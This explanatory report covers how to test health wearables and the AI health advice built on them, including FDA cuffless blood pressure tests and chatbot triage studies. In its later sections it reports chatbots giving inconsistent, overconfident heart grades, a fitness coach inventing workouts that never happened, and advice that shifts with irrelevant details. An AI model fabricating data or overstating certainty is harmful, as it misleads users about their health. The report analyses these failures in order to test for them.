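Drift can increase the spread of errors or shift them all in one direction. Suppose a band's errors have an SD of 6 mmHg just after calibration, and each user's error then changes by a random amount each day, with an SD of 1 mmHg. Variances add, so the SD of the errors is √(36 + 14), or 7.1 mmHg, after two weeks and √(36 + 28), or 8.0 mmHg, after four. If every user's reading instead drifts upward by 0.2 mmHg a day, the SD stays at 6 mmHg but the mean error rises by 5.6 mmHg over four weeks.

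There is little evidence on real drift. *Blood Pressure Measurement Based on the Camera and Inertial Measurement Unit* followed 15 people for a month after a single calibration of a phone-based method. The systolic errors remained satisfactory on average, but their SD tended to grow. *Upper-Arm Photoplethysmographic Sensor with One-Time Calibration for Long-Term Blood Pressure Monitoring* reports an SD of 7.24 mmHg at the start of a similar one-month follow-up. Independent drift with an SD of only about 3.4 mmHg would raise that to 8 mmHg. *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations* (the RECAMO study) is more encouraging. It checked 85 patients just before their recalibration on day 28 and found a mean systolic error of 2.49 mmHg with an SD of 3.10 mmHg.

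One way to avoid an outdated calibration is to do without a cuff. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring*, reports that the FDA has cleared a ring that needs no manual calibration. An error in the user's cuff can't affect such a device, but the device has to infer absolute pressure from the pulse signal and perhaps from facts such as age and weight. People whose arteries are unusual for their age may get readings that are wrong in the same direction every day.

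### The FDA's three tests

The FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (January 2026), a draft guidance for companies seeking clearance, proposes tests for these problems. Participants sit at rest during the three main tests, unless the company intends the device for other conditions.

| Test | What the company does | What the test catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
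| Static | Compares the device with the reference shortly after setup | Large errors at rest | A device that repeats its calibration value |
| Stability | Repeats the comparison up to the end of the period on the label | Drift | Failure to follow changes, if pressures stay similar |
| Change | Raises and lowers participants' pressure, then compares again | A device that stays near its calibration value | Failure during sleep or after new medication |

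For a device labelled as accurate for 28 days, the company would run the static test on day 1 and the stability test around day 14 and again on day 28, at varying times of day. The change test applies to devices that use calibration, a stored earlier state or personal details. At least 30% of its measurements should be increases of at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the starting value, and at least 30% should be decreases of at least that size.

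A company would test at least 85 people aged 21 to 50, and at least 85 more from each special population the product is for. These populations include people over 50, children, pregnant women, people with irregular heart rhythms and people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels. A product for all the adult groups on that list would need 425 participants. As in the oximeter draft, at least a quarter of participants should come from each of three bands of the Monk skin-tone scale.

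The mean error should be within ±5 mmHg and the SD below 8 mmHg in every test and population. A second criterion lowers the permitted SD as the mean error grows. Without it, a device with a mean error of 5 mmHg and an SD just under 8 mmHg could pass even though about 30% of its readings would be off by more than 10 mmHg. The company can't pool results from different tests, so a good result on a static test can't offset a bad result on a change test.

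The separate change test matters because a stability test can be surprisingly easy to pass. Tan, Gnanenthiran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the ability of a commercially available cuffless wearable device*, recorded 37 people's blood pressure with a cuff for 24 hours, twice, about a week apart. The two systolic averages differed by almost nothing overall, with an SD of 6.8 mmHg. A device that displayed the first average a week later would therefore have met the limits of 5 and 8. (Single readings vary more than daily averages, so an actual stability test would be somewhat harder.)

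A device can also pass the change test while registering only half of each change. Suppose 30% of measurements are 15 mmHg above the calibration value, 30% are 15 mmHg below it and the rest are unchanged. A device that repeats the calibration value has an SD of 11.6 mmHg and fails. But a device that registers half of each change, with a random error of 5 mmHg, has an SD of 7.7 mmHg. Its mean error is zero because its errors for increases and decreases cancel, so it would meet the basic limits. Companies should therefore report the mean error for increases and decreases separately. This device would then fail in both directions, because it would read 7.5 mmHg too low after an increase and 7.5 mmHg too high after a decrease.

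The way the company changes participants' blood pressure also matters. Exercise raises heart rate and blood pressure together, so software could pass the test by tracking heart rate instead of blood pressure. Natural changes represent everyday use better, as the FDA acknowledges, but are harder to obtain in a study. Recruiting people who already take blood pressure drugs wouldn't be enough, because the test would also have to include people who start a drug or change their dose after calibration.

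The draft is also weaker on skin tone than the agency's draft for oximeters, because it sets no limit on the difference between skin-tone bands. With a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, a comparison between two bands of about 22 people each (a quarter of 85) would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of nearly 7 mmHg, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance by early December 2026. In March, it still listed the document as a draft on its website, but added that the recommendations "reflect current review practices", so companies already have a reason to follow them. Products that avoid FDA review also avoid these tests. Whoop's blood pressure feature is an example, because the company changed it to meet the rules for wellness products (Reuter, 2026, *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*).

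The European Society of Hypertension has six tests for cuffless devices, described in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, and one of them compares waking and sleeping pressure. The American Heart Association expects ISO 81060-7, an international standard now in preparation, to cover awake testing in a laboratory but not sleep or drug treatment. Alpert, Sola and Friedman, in *Letter to the Editor*, reply that such laboratory protocols have brought tens of millions of useful monitors to market over four decades. (Sola works for Aktiia, a maker of cuffless bands, and Friedman has advised it.) That record comes mainly from cuffs, which measure the pressure afresh each time. A calibrated band can be accurate in the laboratory because it relies on a stored calibration reading, so the record is weak evidence of how well the band will work at night.

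### What happens at night and after a change in medication

Blood pressure normally drops during sleep, and a missing dip is a sign of higher cardiovascular risk. Tan and colleagues tested whether Aktiia's optical wristband could detect this. Forty-one people in Athens and Perth, most of them with hypertension, wore the band for 6 to 12 days and a cuff monitor for the first and last 24 hours.

| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Band | Cuff monitor |
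|---|---|---|
| Daytime average | 128 | 127 |
| Night-time average | 124 | 108 |
| Average drop at night | 4.8 | 19.7 |

The band was almost exactly right on average during the day, but at night it read about 15 mmHg too high and registered only a quarter of the dip in blood pressure that the cuff measured. The band's readings showed 40 of the 41 people lacking a normal dip, compared with 7 in the cuff's readings. Tan and colleagues also cite a study by the band's developers in which a cuff monitor recorded a dip 3.4 times as large as the band's.

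Tan and colleagues then followed patients whose doctors had increased their blood pressure medication. After two weeks, the cuff showed an average drop of 19.7 mmHg, while the band showed a drop of 1.0 mmHg. A patient relying on the band would have concluded that the treatment had failed and might have asked for a higher dose. Only three of the eight patients recruited provided complete data, so the result suggests a problem but can't reliably estimate the size of the error. Aktiia (2025) acknowledges in a case study that research has questioned how well its device tracks night-time dips and the effects of medication changes.

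Other trials have had better results. *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* found that a cuffless device and a home cuff agreed well on the change in systolic pressure after a change in medication, again in a small number of patients. A company could settle the question for a given device by measuring both changes in more people. If the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, a trial with 30 patients would estimate the average difference to within about 4 mmHg.

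Results at night vary as well. The RECAMO study found nearly the same average absolute difference from a cuff monitor during sleep (3.78 mmHg) as during waking hours (3.59 mmHg). Based on the study's percentages, about 37 patients appear to have had night readings. They included some whose pressure rose during sleep, which makes the study a good test of both rises and falls. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* reports acceptable agreement for the CART BP Pro ring, although the ring agreed only moderately with the cuff on whose pressure dipped normally at night.

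As with oximeters, a result for one blood pressure monitor doesn't carry over to another, according to *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, a review of 63 sources. The trials suggest that some cuffless devices can track blood pressure changes at night, that at least one has failed badly, and that the evidence on medication is too limited to justify adjusting treatment based on a band's readings.

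### How false alarms accumulate

A small daily risk of a false alarm becomes a large one over months of use. If an alert wrongly goes off on 1% of days and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, over 30 days and 97% over a year. An app with five such independent alerts would send at least one false alarm to 78% of its users within a month. Keeping the monthly risk for a single alert at 5% would require a daily rate of about 0.17%.

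Errors on different days are rarely independent, because a band that reads high today will probably read high tomorrow. Suppose a band's daily errors have a total SD of 8 mmHg, and every user's true pressure is 18.6 mmHg below the alert threshold. The alert then goes off on 1% of days overall. The table compares errors that are new each day with errors that are partly permanent (an SD of 6 mmHg between people and 5.3 mmHg from day to day).

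| Over 30 days | Errors new each day | Errors partly permanent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 1,000 users | 300 | 300 |
| Users with at least one | 26% | 12% |
| Average number for each of those users | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The total number of false alarms is the same, but persistent errors concentrate them in fewer people. A user whose band always reads 12 mmHg too high gets a false alarm on about 11% of days, while one whose band has no persistent error gets one on about 0.02% of days. If the persistent error is related to users' skin tone or age, most of the false alarms may go to one group.

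Users and doctors can easily mistake repeated alarms for confirmation. If days were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen only about once in a million three-day periods, but about once in 850 for the user whose band reads 12 mmHg high. A rule that requires three alerts in a row before notifying the user therefore works well for most people and worst for those whose band has a large permanent error. A cuff reading is a much better check, because a cuff is unlikely to share the band's error.

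A company can't work out the monthly false-alarm rate from a one-day study. It has to follow the same people for at least a month and report how many people received a false alarm and how many alarms each of them received. Missed cases also cluster in the same people, since a band that always reads low for someone can fail to send an alert month after month.

### When a trend is more reliable than a single reading

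Companies and reviewers often defend wearables by saying that users should ignore single values and watch the trend. The argument has a sound basis. If a band always reads 8 mmHg high, the error cancels when the user subtracts last month's reading from this month's. More generally, if two readings have errors with the same SD, s, and a correlation of r, the variance of the error in their difference is:

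variance of difference = 2 × s² × (1 − r)

If the error in a single reading has an SD of 8 mmHg and the errors in two readings have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference between the readings has an SD of 3.6 mmHg. With no correlation, that SD is 11.3 mmHg. A measured change is more accurate than a single reading only when the correlation is above 0.5. Higher correlation makes comparisons over time more precise, but it also makes a daily average less precise.

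But cancelling a constant error is not enough if the device also understates change. Suppose a band registers a quarter of every change, as Aktiia's did on average at night. When the true pressure falls by 20 mmHg, the band shows a fall of 5, and no constant correction will recover the other 15. A band that only repeated its calibration value would show a steady trend, which might reassure a user. The Samsung watch in *Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy* had a related problem in 40 patients, overestimating low systolic pressures and underestimating high ones.

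Drift creates the opposite problem by showing a trend when blood pressure hasn't changed. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.2 mmHg a day adds 5.6 mmHg over four weeks, about as much as a modest real change in blood pressure. When the user recalibrates, the reading drops back, which may look like the effect of a new diet. Recalibration also adds a random step. If each cuff calibration has an error SD of 5 mmHg, the step between two calibrations has an SD of 7.1 mmHg even when neither the person nor the sensor has changed. The app should mark each calibration on the graph and avoid calculating a trend across it.

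The defence works much better for resting heart rate, which a watch can count directly, than for cuffless blood pressure. To support a claim about trends, a company should test how accurately the device measures change. It can plot the device's change against the reference's change for each person and calculate the slope, which should be close to 1. A slope of 0.25 means the device registers only a quarter of the change.

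### Illness, pregnancy and software updates

Many apps compare each new reading with a personal baseline, such as the user's average over the past two weeks. This helps because healthy people's readings differ widely. A resting heart rate of 72 may be normal for one person and a sign of fever in another. But the baseline is also an estimate, and a change in the user's health can shift it enough that the app misses the change.

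Suppose an app compares a user's resting heart rate with their average over the previous two weeks. The user's rate is normally 60 beats per minute and rises to 72 when they are ill, so on the first day it is 12 above the baseline. After a week of illness, half the baseline readings come from sick days, so the baseline is 66 and the difference is only 6. After two weeks, the difference is zero and the app may report that everything is normal. When the user recovers, a healthy 60 looks unusually low. An older, fixed baseline avoids this but doesn't adjust to lasting changes, such as those from training. The best compromise is to stop updating the baseline while readings are unusual and ask the user what has changed.

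A personal baseline also can't detect a condition the user already had when they bought the device. Someone who has had high blood pressure for years will have a high baseline and see no deviation from it. Apps therefore need fixed medical limits as well as personal ones.

The normal range changes during pregnancy. Blood pressure usually falls in the first half and rises again later, while resting heart rate goes up. Suppose a woman's systolic pressure is 120 before pregnancy, 108 at 20 weeks and 132 at 34 weeks. The last reading is 12 above the first and 24 above the second. An app that uses only the pre-pregnancy baseline could understate the rise, while one that uses only the 20-week baseline could raise an alarm over the part of the rise that is normal. Pregnancy also changes the blood vessels, so a calibration done beforehand may no longer be accurate. This is a good reason to test pregnant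 women as a separate population, as the FDA recommends, rather than apply results from other adults to them.

A software update can change a trend when users' health has not changed. If a new algorithm places pulse peaks slightly differently, every user's measured heart rate variability may fall by 3 milliseconds on the day of the update. The errors before and after the update are then less strongly correlated, which removes the advantage of comparing readings over time.

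A company can prevent most of this by running the old and new versions on the same recordings before release. If it has kept the raw signals, it can recalculate each user's history with the new version. Otherwise, it should start a new baseline and mark the date on the graph. A correction based on the average shift isn't enough, because the shift may differ between people. After release, the company can also look for steps that appear in thousands of users' data on the same day, which are far more likely to come from the software than from the users' health. The FDA may soon say more about how companies should manage such changes, since Taylor reports that the agency's top priorities for the year include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle.

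## When a language model turns estimates into advice

A language model can give poor advice even when the estimates it receives are as accurate as the device allows. The estimates often come with no indication of their uncertainty, and the model can write as confidently about a rough guess as about a laboratory result. Its advice can fail in four main ways, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | Example | Test |
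|---|---|---|
| Treating an estimate as a fact | The model grades a user's heart on a watch's guess at VO2 max | Enter both ends of the estimate's likely range and see whether the advice changes |
| Giving different answers to the same data | One record gets an F and later a B | Submit the same record many times in new conversations |
| Inventing data | A summary describes a workout that never happened | Ask about things the record does not contain |
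| Advising differently by group | Two people with the same symptoms get different advice because of their race | Change only that detail and compare the answers |

### A decade of watch data and a failing grade

In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave the newly launched ChatGPT Health access to an Apple Health record with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The column, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, covers one person's record, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

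ChatGPT first praised the columnist's sleep and activity and suggested asking a doctor about a rise in resting heart rate. When the columnist asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave an F. When the columnist challenged the grade, ChatGPT described it as a rough reading from device data alone and offered a more useful one if the columnist connected their medical records. After the columnist did so, the grade rose to a D.

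The columnist's doctor rejected the F, saying the risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis "baseless". ChatGPT had the columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it relied heavily on the watch's VO2 max, which tends to read low, and on heart rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main factor. It also did not flag the large swings in resting heart rate that appeared each time the columnist got a new watch.

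The columnist then asked for the grade repeatedly, and it ranged from F to B. Between conversations, ChatGPT lost the columnist's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left recent blood tests out of its analysis. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave the same heart a C at first, and grades between C and B− when asked again. It also accepted the VO2 max estimate too readily, grading it D+. The doctor ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which neither chatbot had suggested.

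OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbot outputs naturally vary and Claude can provide only general context for health data. Both companies say their products don't give clinical assessments, but it's hard to read a letter grade for someone's heart as anything else. The chatbots could have declined to give a grade, as they did when the columnist asked for an estimated age at death. OpenAI's July version might give the same record more consistent grades.

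### How to test for overconfidence and inconsistency

A tester can check whether a model treats an estimate as a fact by varying the estimate across its likely range. Suppose a watch estimates someone's VO2 max at 42, with a likely range of 30 to 54. The tester submits the record with values of 30, 42 and 54, keeping everything else the same. If the advice stays the same, the error is harmless. If it changes from "see a doctor" to "excellent fitness", the response to the original record should explain that the watch can't distinguish these cases and rely on better evidence, such as cuff readings.

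The tester can also describe the same value once as a treadmill result and once as a watch estimate. The model should give more cautious advice for the watch estimate. In another useful test, the tester raises the resting heart rate in the record by 5 beats per minute from the day a new watch appears. A good response would mention the change of device before suggesting a change in health.

Testing consistency requires many repetitions, each in a new conversation. Suppose 20 requests for a grade produce four Fs, five Ds, eight Cs and three Bs. Two answers chosen at random would agree only about 25% of the time, so a single grade gives the user little information. Finding rare errors takes even more repetitions. If 5% of answers are dangerous, a tester needs 59 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

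A developer can make answers more alike by reducing the randomness in how the model chooses words, but an F every time would still be wrong. The grade might also change if the user worded the request differently or the data came in a different order, so the tester should vary both.

### Invented workouts and missing records

Users have accused Google Health's AI coach of making up data. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* describes complaints from August 2026 about summaries of workouts that never took place. One Fitbit Inspire user received an analysis of their exercise form, which that tracker can't measure. Other users reported wrong nutrition facts, according to TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’*. ChatGPT has drawn similar complaints, including one writer's in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*.

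In October, Google released an update that addressed problems with the coach's memory, customisation and connection to Apple Health, according to *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026). Stinson still found dissatisfied users at the end of November, although some considered the coach only a minor drawback. These reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because people are more likely to post about a false summary than a correct one, and nobody has counted the correct ones.

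Before release, a company can ask the model about data known to be missing and measure how often it invents an answer. A tester might delete Tuesday's run from a record and ask how the run went, or ask for the latest cholesterol result when the record has none. The model should answer that the record doesn't contain this information. The tester should also check every number in an ordinary summary against the record. If the model invents nothing in response to 300 questions about missing data, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably below 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false summaries in every million the app writes.

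### How well chatbots judge urgency

A wrong answer can do the most harm in triage, deciding how soon someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions, called vignettes, and submitted each in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

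The language model recommended too low a level of care in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), advising care within 24 to 48 hours instead. It recommended too high a level in 83 of 128 answers (65%) about problems that people could monitor at home. But when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks, 93% of its answers were correct.

The 52% comes from only four vignettes about two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT never recommended too little care. The 52% is therefore not ChatGPT's error rate for emergencies in general.

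Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues questioned the result for a different reason in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The original instructions required the model to answer with a single letter and prohibited it from asking questions. The researchers didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the basic version of each vignette to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

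| How the models received and answered the four emergency vignettes | Answers scored as too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answered in prose | 50% |
| The same message, answered with one letter | 21% |

Every prose answer scored as not urgent enough still recommended same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom or home test got worse. The scoring system had no level for such advice and counted it as care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician judged 20 of 23 sampled prose answers to be safe. But the model generated new answers for each format, so the comparison can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

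These results show that a triage error rate means little unless the reader knows the format of the test. They don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for one of the same four basic vignettes in the original study. The newer models also had trouble with one asthma vignette in every format, although the clinician who reviewed their answers didn't think it was clearly an emergency.

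*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), another study of newer chatbots, found fewer errors in a different field. Of 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies, 23 (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%) recommended too little care. All 23 recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

### Whether advice depends on who is asking

In the ChatGPT Health study, Ramaswamy and colleagues also used the 16 versions of each vignette to test for unequal treatment. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or removed an obstacle such as poor insurance, and added or removed a comment from a friend or relative. In this kind of counterfactual test, if two versions differ in only one detail, any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

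ChatGPT recommended too little care in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a true gap from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the study doesn't show equal treatment. If the true rates were 14.3% and 17.0%, a study would need about 2,800 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing matched pairs can lower that number, but repeating the same few vignettes can't replace writing new ones.

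The friend's comment had a clearer effect. When two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed answers remained medically acceptable, but a friend saying "it's nothing serious" gives the model no medical information.

Some details should change the advice. For example, high blood pressure is more urgent during pregnancy. Before the test, clinicians should list which details should change the advice, in which direction, and which should not. The test can then detect when the advice fails to change with a relevant detail or changes with an irrelevant one.

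Advice can also be unequal because people differ in what they can tell the model. When the six newer models answered in prose, 84.7% of their answers were acceptable for vignettes with test results or vital signs, compared with 72.6% for vignettes with symptoms alone. People who own a blood pressure cuff or have recent blood tests may therefore get better advice than people who don't, even if the model never learns their race or income.

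### What clinicians' ratings can and cannot detect

Companies often ask clinicians to rate a model's advice, as Google did for SensorFM. Narayanswamy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write three health summaries for each of 31 real people. All three used demographic facts and daily watch data. One also used SensorFM's predictions, such as whether the person had high blood pressure, and another used the person's true health labels instead. Four clinicians each rated every summary for harm, context, personalisation, justifiability and relevance, without knowing which data it was based on. This produced 1,860 ratings.

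Summaries based on predictions scored higher than the basic summaries and not significantly worse than those based on true labels (p = 0.396). Narayanswamy and colleagues conclude that the predictions are comparable to the true labels when a health agent uses them as context.

Another explanation is that the raters couldn't detect wrong information. A clinician who can recognise bad medical reasoning still can't tell that a summary gives the wrong cholesterol status without knowing the right one. Many of the predictions were probably wrong. For insulin resistance, SensorFM would rank a person without the condition above a person with it about 24% of the time. If the raters could have noticed such errors, they should have rated summaries based on correct information somewhat higher, unless most of the 31 people happened to have accurate predictions.

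Expert ratings have some value. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians' ratings clearly separated three chatbots on accuracy and urgency, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. But the physicians could judge those answers using their general medical knowledge, whereas judging a claim about a particular person requires that person's data.

To settle the question, the researchers could add a fourth set of summaries, each using another person's predictions, and see whether the ratings drop. If they don't, the clinicians are rewarding detail rather than accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used a similar design with 46 physicians, whose invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers were wrong. As its title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers.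 Without such a test, the SensorFM study is good evidence that extra information makes summaries seem more personal and relevant, but weak evidence that the predictions are accurate enough to use for advice.

### What health benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models cheaply. Early medical benchmarks used exam questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI developed alongside ChatGPT Health, is a newer kind that scores open-ended health conversations against expert-written lists of criteria called rubrics. It also covers emergency triage.

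A rubric can assess much more of a response than an exam question can, but a response can score well despite a serious error. Suppose a response meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, including explaining the symptoms well and using plain language, but doesn't meet the tenth, which is telling the user to call an ambulance. The response scores 90% and is still dangerous. Giving that criterion more weight helps, but a company should also report failures on it separately.

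A response may also meet a rubric's quality criteria even though it reassures, refers or asks questions at the wrong moment, as Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) point out in *CARE-Bench*. In one example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 recommended sitting down and eating something, listed more than a dozen reasons to call emergency services, described possible causes and only then asked about the symptoms. Each part was medically relevant, but a dizzy person would have trouble finding the next step.

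CARE-Bench reveals a patient's information in stages and checks whether the model chooses the right action at each stage: asking for more information, or recommending self-care, a visit to a clinician or urgent care. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages. Their main score averages performance across the four actions, and a perfect score is 100. The models scored 31 to 50 without special instructions and 47 to 63 when told to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of answers, even with those instructions.

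These low scores may partly reflect how the benchmark was made. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and classified the models' answers. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that GPT-5.5 had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. Experienced clinicians might disagree with some of the answers the benchmark treats as correct. The finding about missing questions is still useful, because a model that advises too early can't use what the user would have told it.

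### What people do with the answers

Even a model that performs well alone may not help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, run from August to October 2024. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, they had to decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

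When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming conditions.

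Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 closely examined conversations, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their answers. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

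Tests without real users did not predict these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users answered the matching scenario correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model acting as a patient. These simulated users did better than real people and varied much less, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real users.

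The three models are now old, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer explanations. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. We can't tell from the results how well people would do with a current chatbot, but they are a strong reason to test chatbots with real users instead of assuming that a better model will help them.

### Why advice needs causal evidence

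Advice to walk more or sleep longer assumes that the change will improve the user's health. Data from watches are not enough to establish this, because they mostly show which habits and health measures occur together.

In November, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) presented a Google system that calculates a "Coachable Health Age" from resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep duration and minutes of active exercise. A second model, SensorWM, was trained on wearable data from about 97,000 people to predict how body signals change after different patterns of activity and sleep. It simulates 12 weeks of a user's life under several possible changes in habits. A language model then turns the most promising simulation into a plan.

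Using a fixed formula for the health age is sensible. When language models estimated a health age directly, their estimates correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.21) with established scores of heart and metabolic health. The formula's correlations with two such scores were 0.51 and 0.36.

The simulations are harder to trust because SensorWM learned from what people chose to do, and those choices depend partly on their health. Suppose healthy people walk 8,000 steps a day and have a resting heart rate of 62, while people with an undiagnosed illness walk 4,000 and have a rate of 72. Even if walking had no effect on heart rate, a model that compares the two groups would predict that a sick person could lower theirs by 10 beats a minute by walking 4,000 more steps a day. SensorWM also uses each person's recent history, which reduces this problem but can't remove it if the history doesn't reveal the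 illness.

Part of the predicted benefit also follows from how the health age is defined. Steps and sleep are inputs to it, so a simulated user who walks more gets a younger health age even if nothing else about their body changes.

Five lifestyle coaches preferred plans based on the simulations to plans based only on past data 71.4% of the time. They also expected people to follow the simulation-based plans more closely. Clinicians judged the exercise limits safe in 99.2% of ratings for the simulation-based plans and 97.6% for the others. But no one followed either kind of plan. Lee and colleagues describe the projections as implied by the model and present their results as support for a future trial.

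Such a trial would randomly assign people to the two kinds of plan and compare their health after 12 weeks. If changes in resting heart rate have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 beats per minute. Until the trial is done, a coaching app can recommend changes that earlier trials support, such as more exercise for most inactive adults, but it shouldn't promise a user that 2,000 more steps will make them a year younger.

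### How to run a fit test

A fit test checks whether advice fits the person and the data behind it. It combines the tests for the four failures and adds realistic conversations and real users.

The tester starts with a varied set of records and has clinicians write the acceptable advice for each. The tester then changes one thing at a time, such as a blood pressure reading, the user's race or a friend's comment, and submits each version repeatedly. Fifty records with ten changes each and 20 repetitions make 10,000 conversations, which software can run automatically. Some changes should mimic realistic sensor problems, such as missed heartbeats, a loose strap or a new watch. In those cases, the advice should either stay the same or include a warning that the data may be wrong.

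Another language model can score most of the answers, but people need to check a sample. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two models used for scoring disagreed on 11.5% of the prose answers. The tester should look separately at advice that is too cautious and advice that isn't cautious enough, because an average could hide a dangerous shift from too much caution to too little.

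The next step is to test full conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions before the tester scores its advice. In one script, the dizzy user might answer that they skipped a meal and recovered quickly, which may need only self-care. In another, they might report sudden weakness on one side of the body, which needs an ambulance. The tester records whether the model asks the question that distinguishes the two cases and how many messages it takes to give the right advice.

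Scripts can't show whether people understand the advice or act on it, so the last part needs volunteers from the population the product will serve. The company can randomly assign them to use the product or their usual sources, then ask what they would do next. With 600 answers per group, as in the study by Bean and colleagues, a trial can detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in correct decisions. For lower-risk advice, such as exercise plans, the company can also follow people for several weeks and measure what they do.

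Testers should report the exact model, its settings, its instructions and the date with every result, since a change to any of these may change the advice. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that half of the randomised studies it examined could not be linked to a specific version of a model. Without these details, a company that updates its model every few months would not know which of its results still applied.

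## Deciding whether a system is ready for release

After testing a system, a company has to decide whether the results are good enough to sell it. The law sometimes requires an outside body to check that decision, but for many wellness products in the United States the company decides alone.

### What the FDA asks of a wellness product

US law defines a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose or treat a disease. In 2016, Congress removed software for a healthy lifestyle from that definition, as long as the software is unrelated to disease. For other low-risk wellness products, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued on 6 January, applies this approach to sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability. The company must offer the estimate solely for wellness,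 and the product must meet six conditions:

- It is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific controls, as a laser could.
- The company does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease.
- The company does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- It has no claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action.
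- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones unless the company has validated them.

Only the last condition concerns accuracy, and the FDA does not define "validated". It gives the manufacturer's own testing and peer-reviewed literature as examples of suitable evidence. Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, and colleagues criticised this gap in a June commentary. According to *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (Martinez, 2026), the policy sets no minimum for study design, sample size, diversity, independent testing or public reporting. A company could call its band's blood pressure values validated whether it tested 20 seated employees in their twenties, just after calibration, or the 425 people that the FDA's draft for cuffless devices can require.

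The FDA states that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. The agency doesn't review these products before sale, and it doesn't require companies to register them, follow the quality rules for making devices, or report injuries and malfunctions to it.

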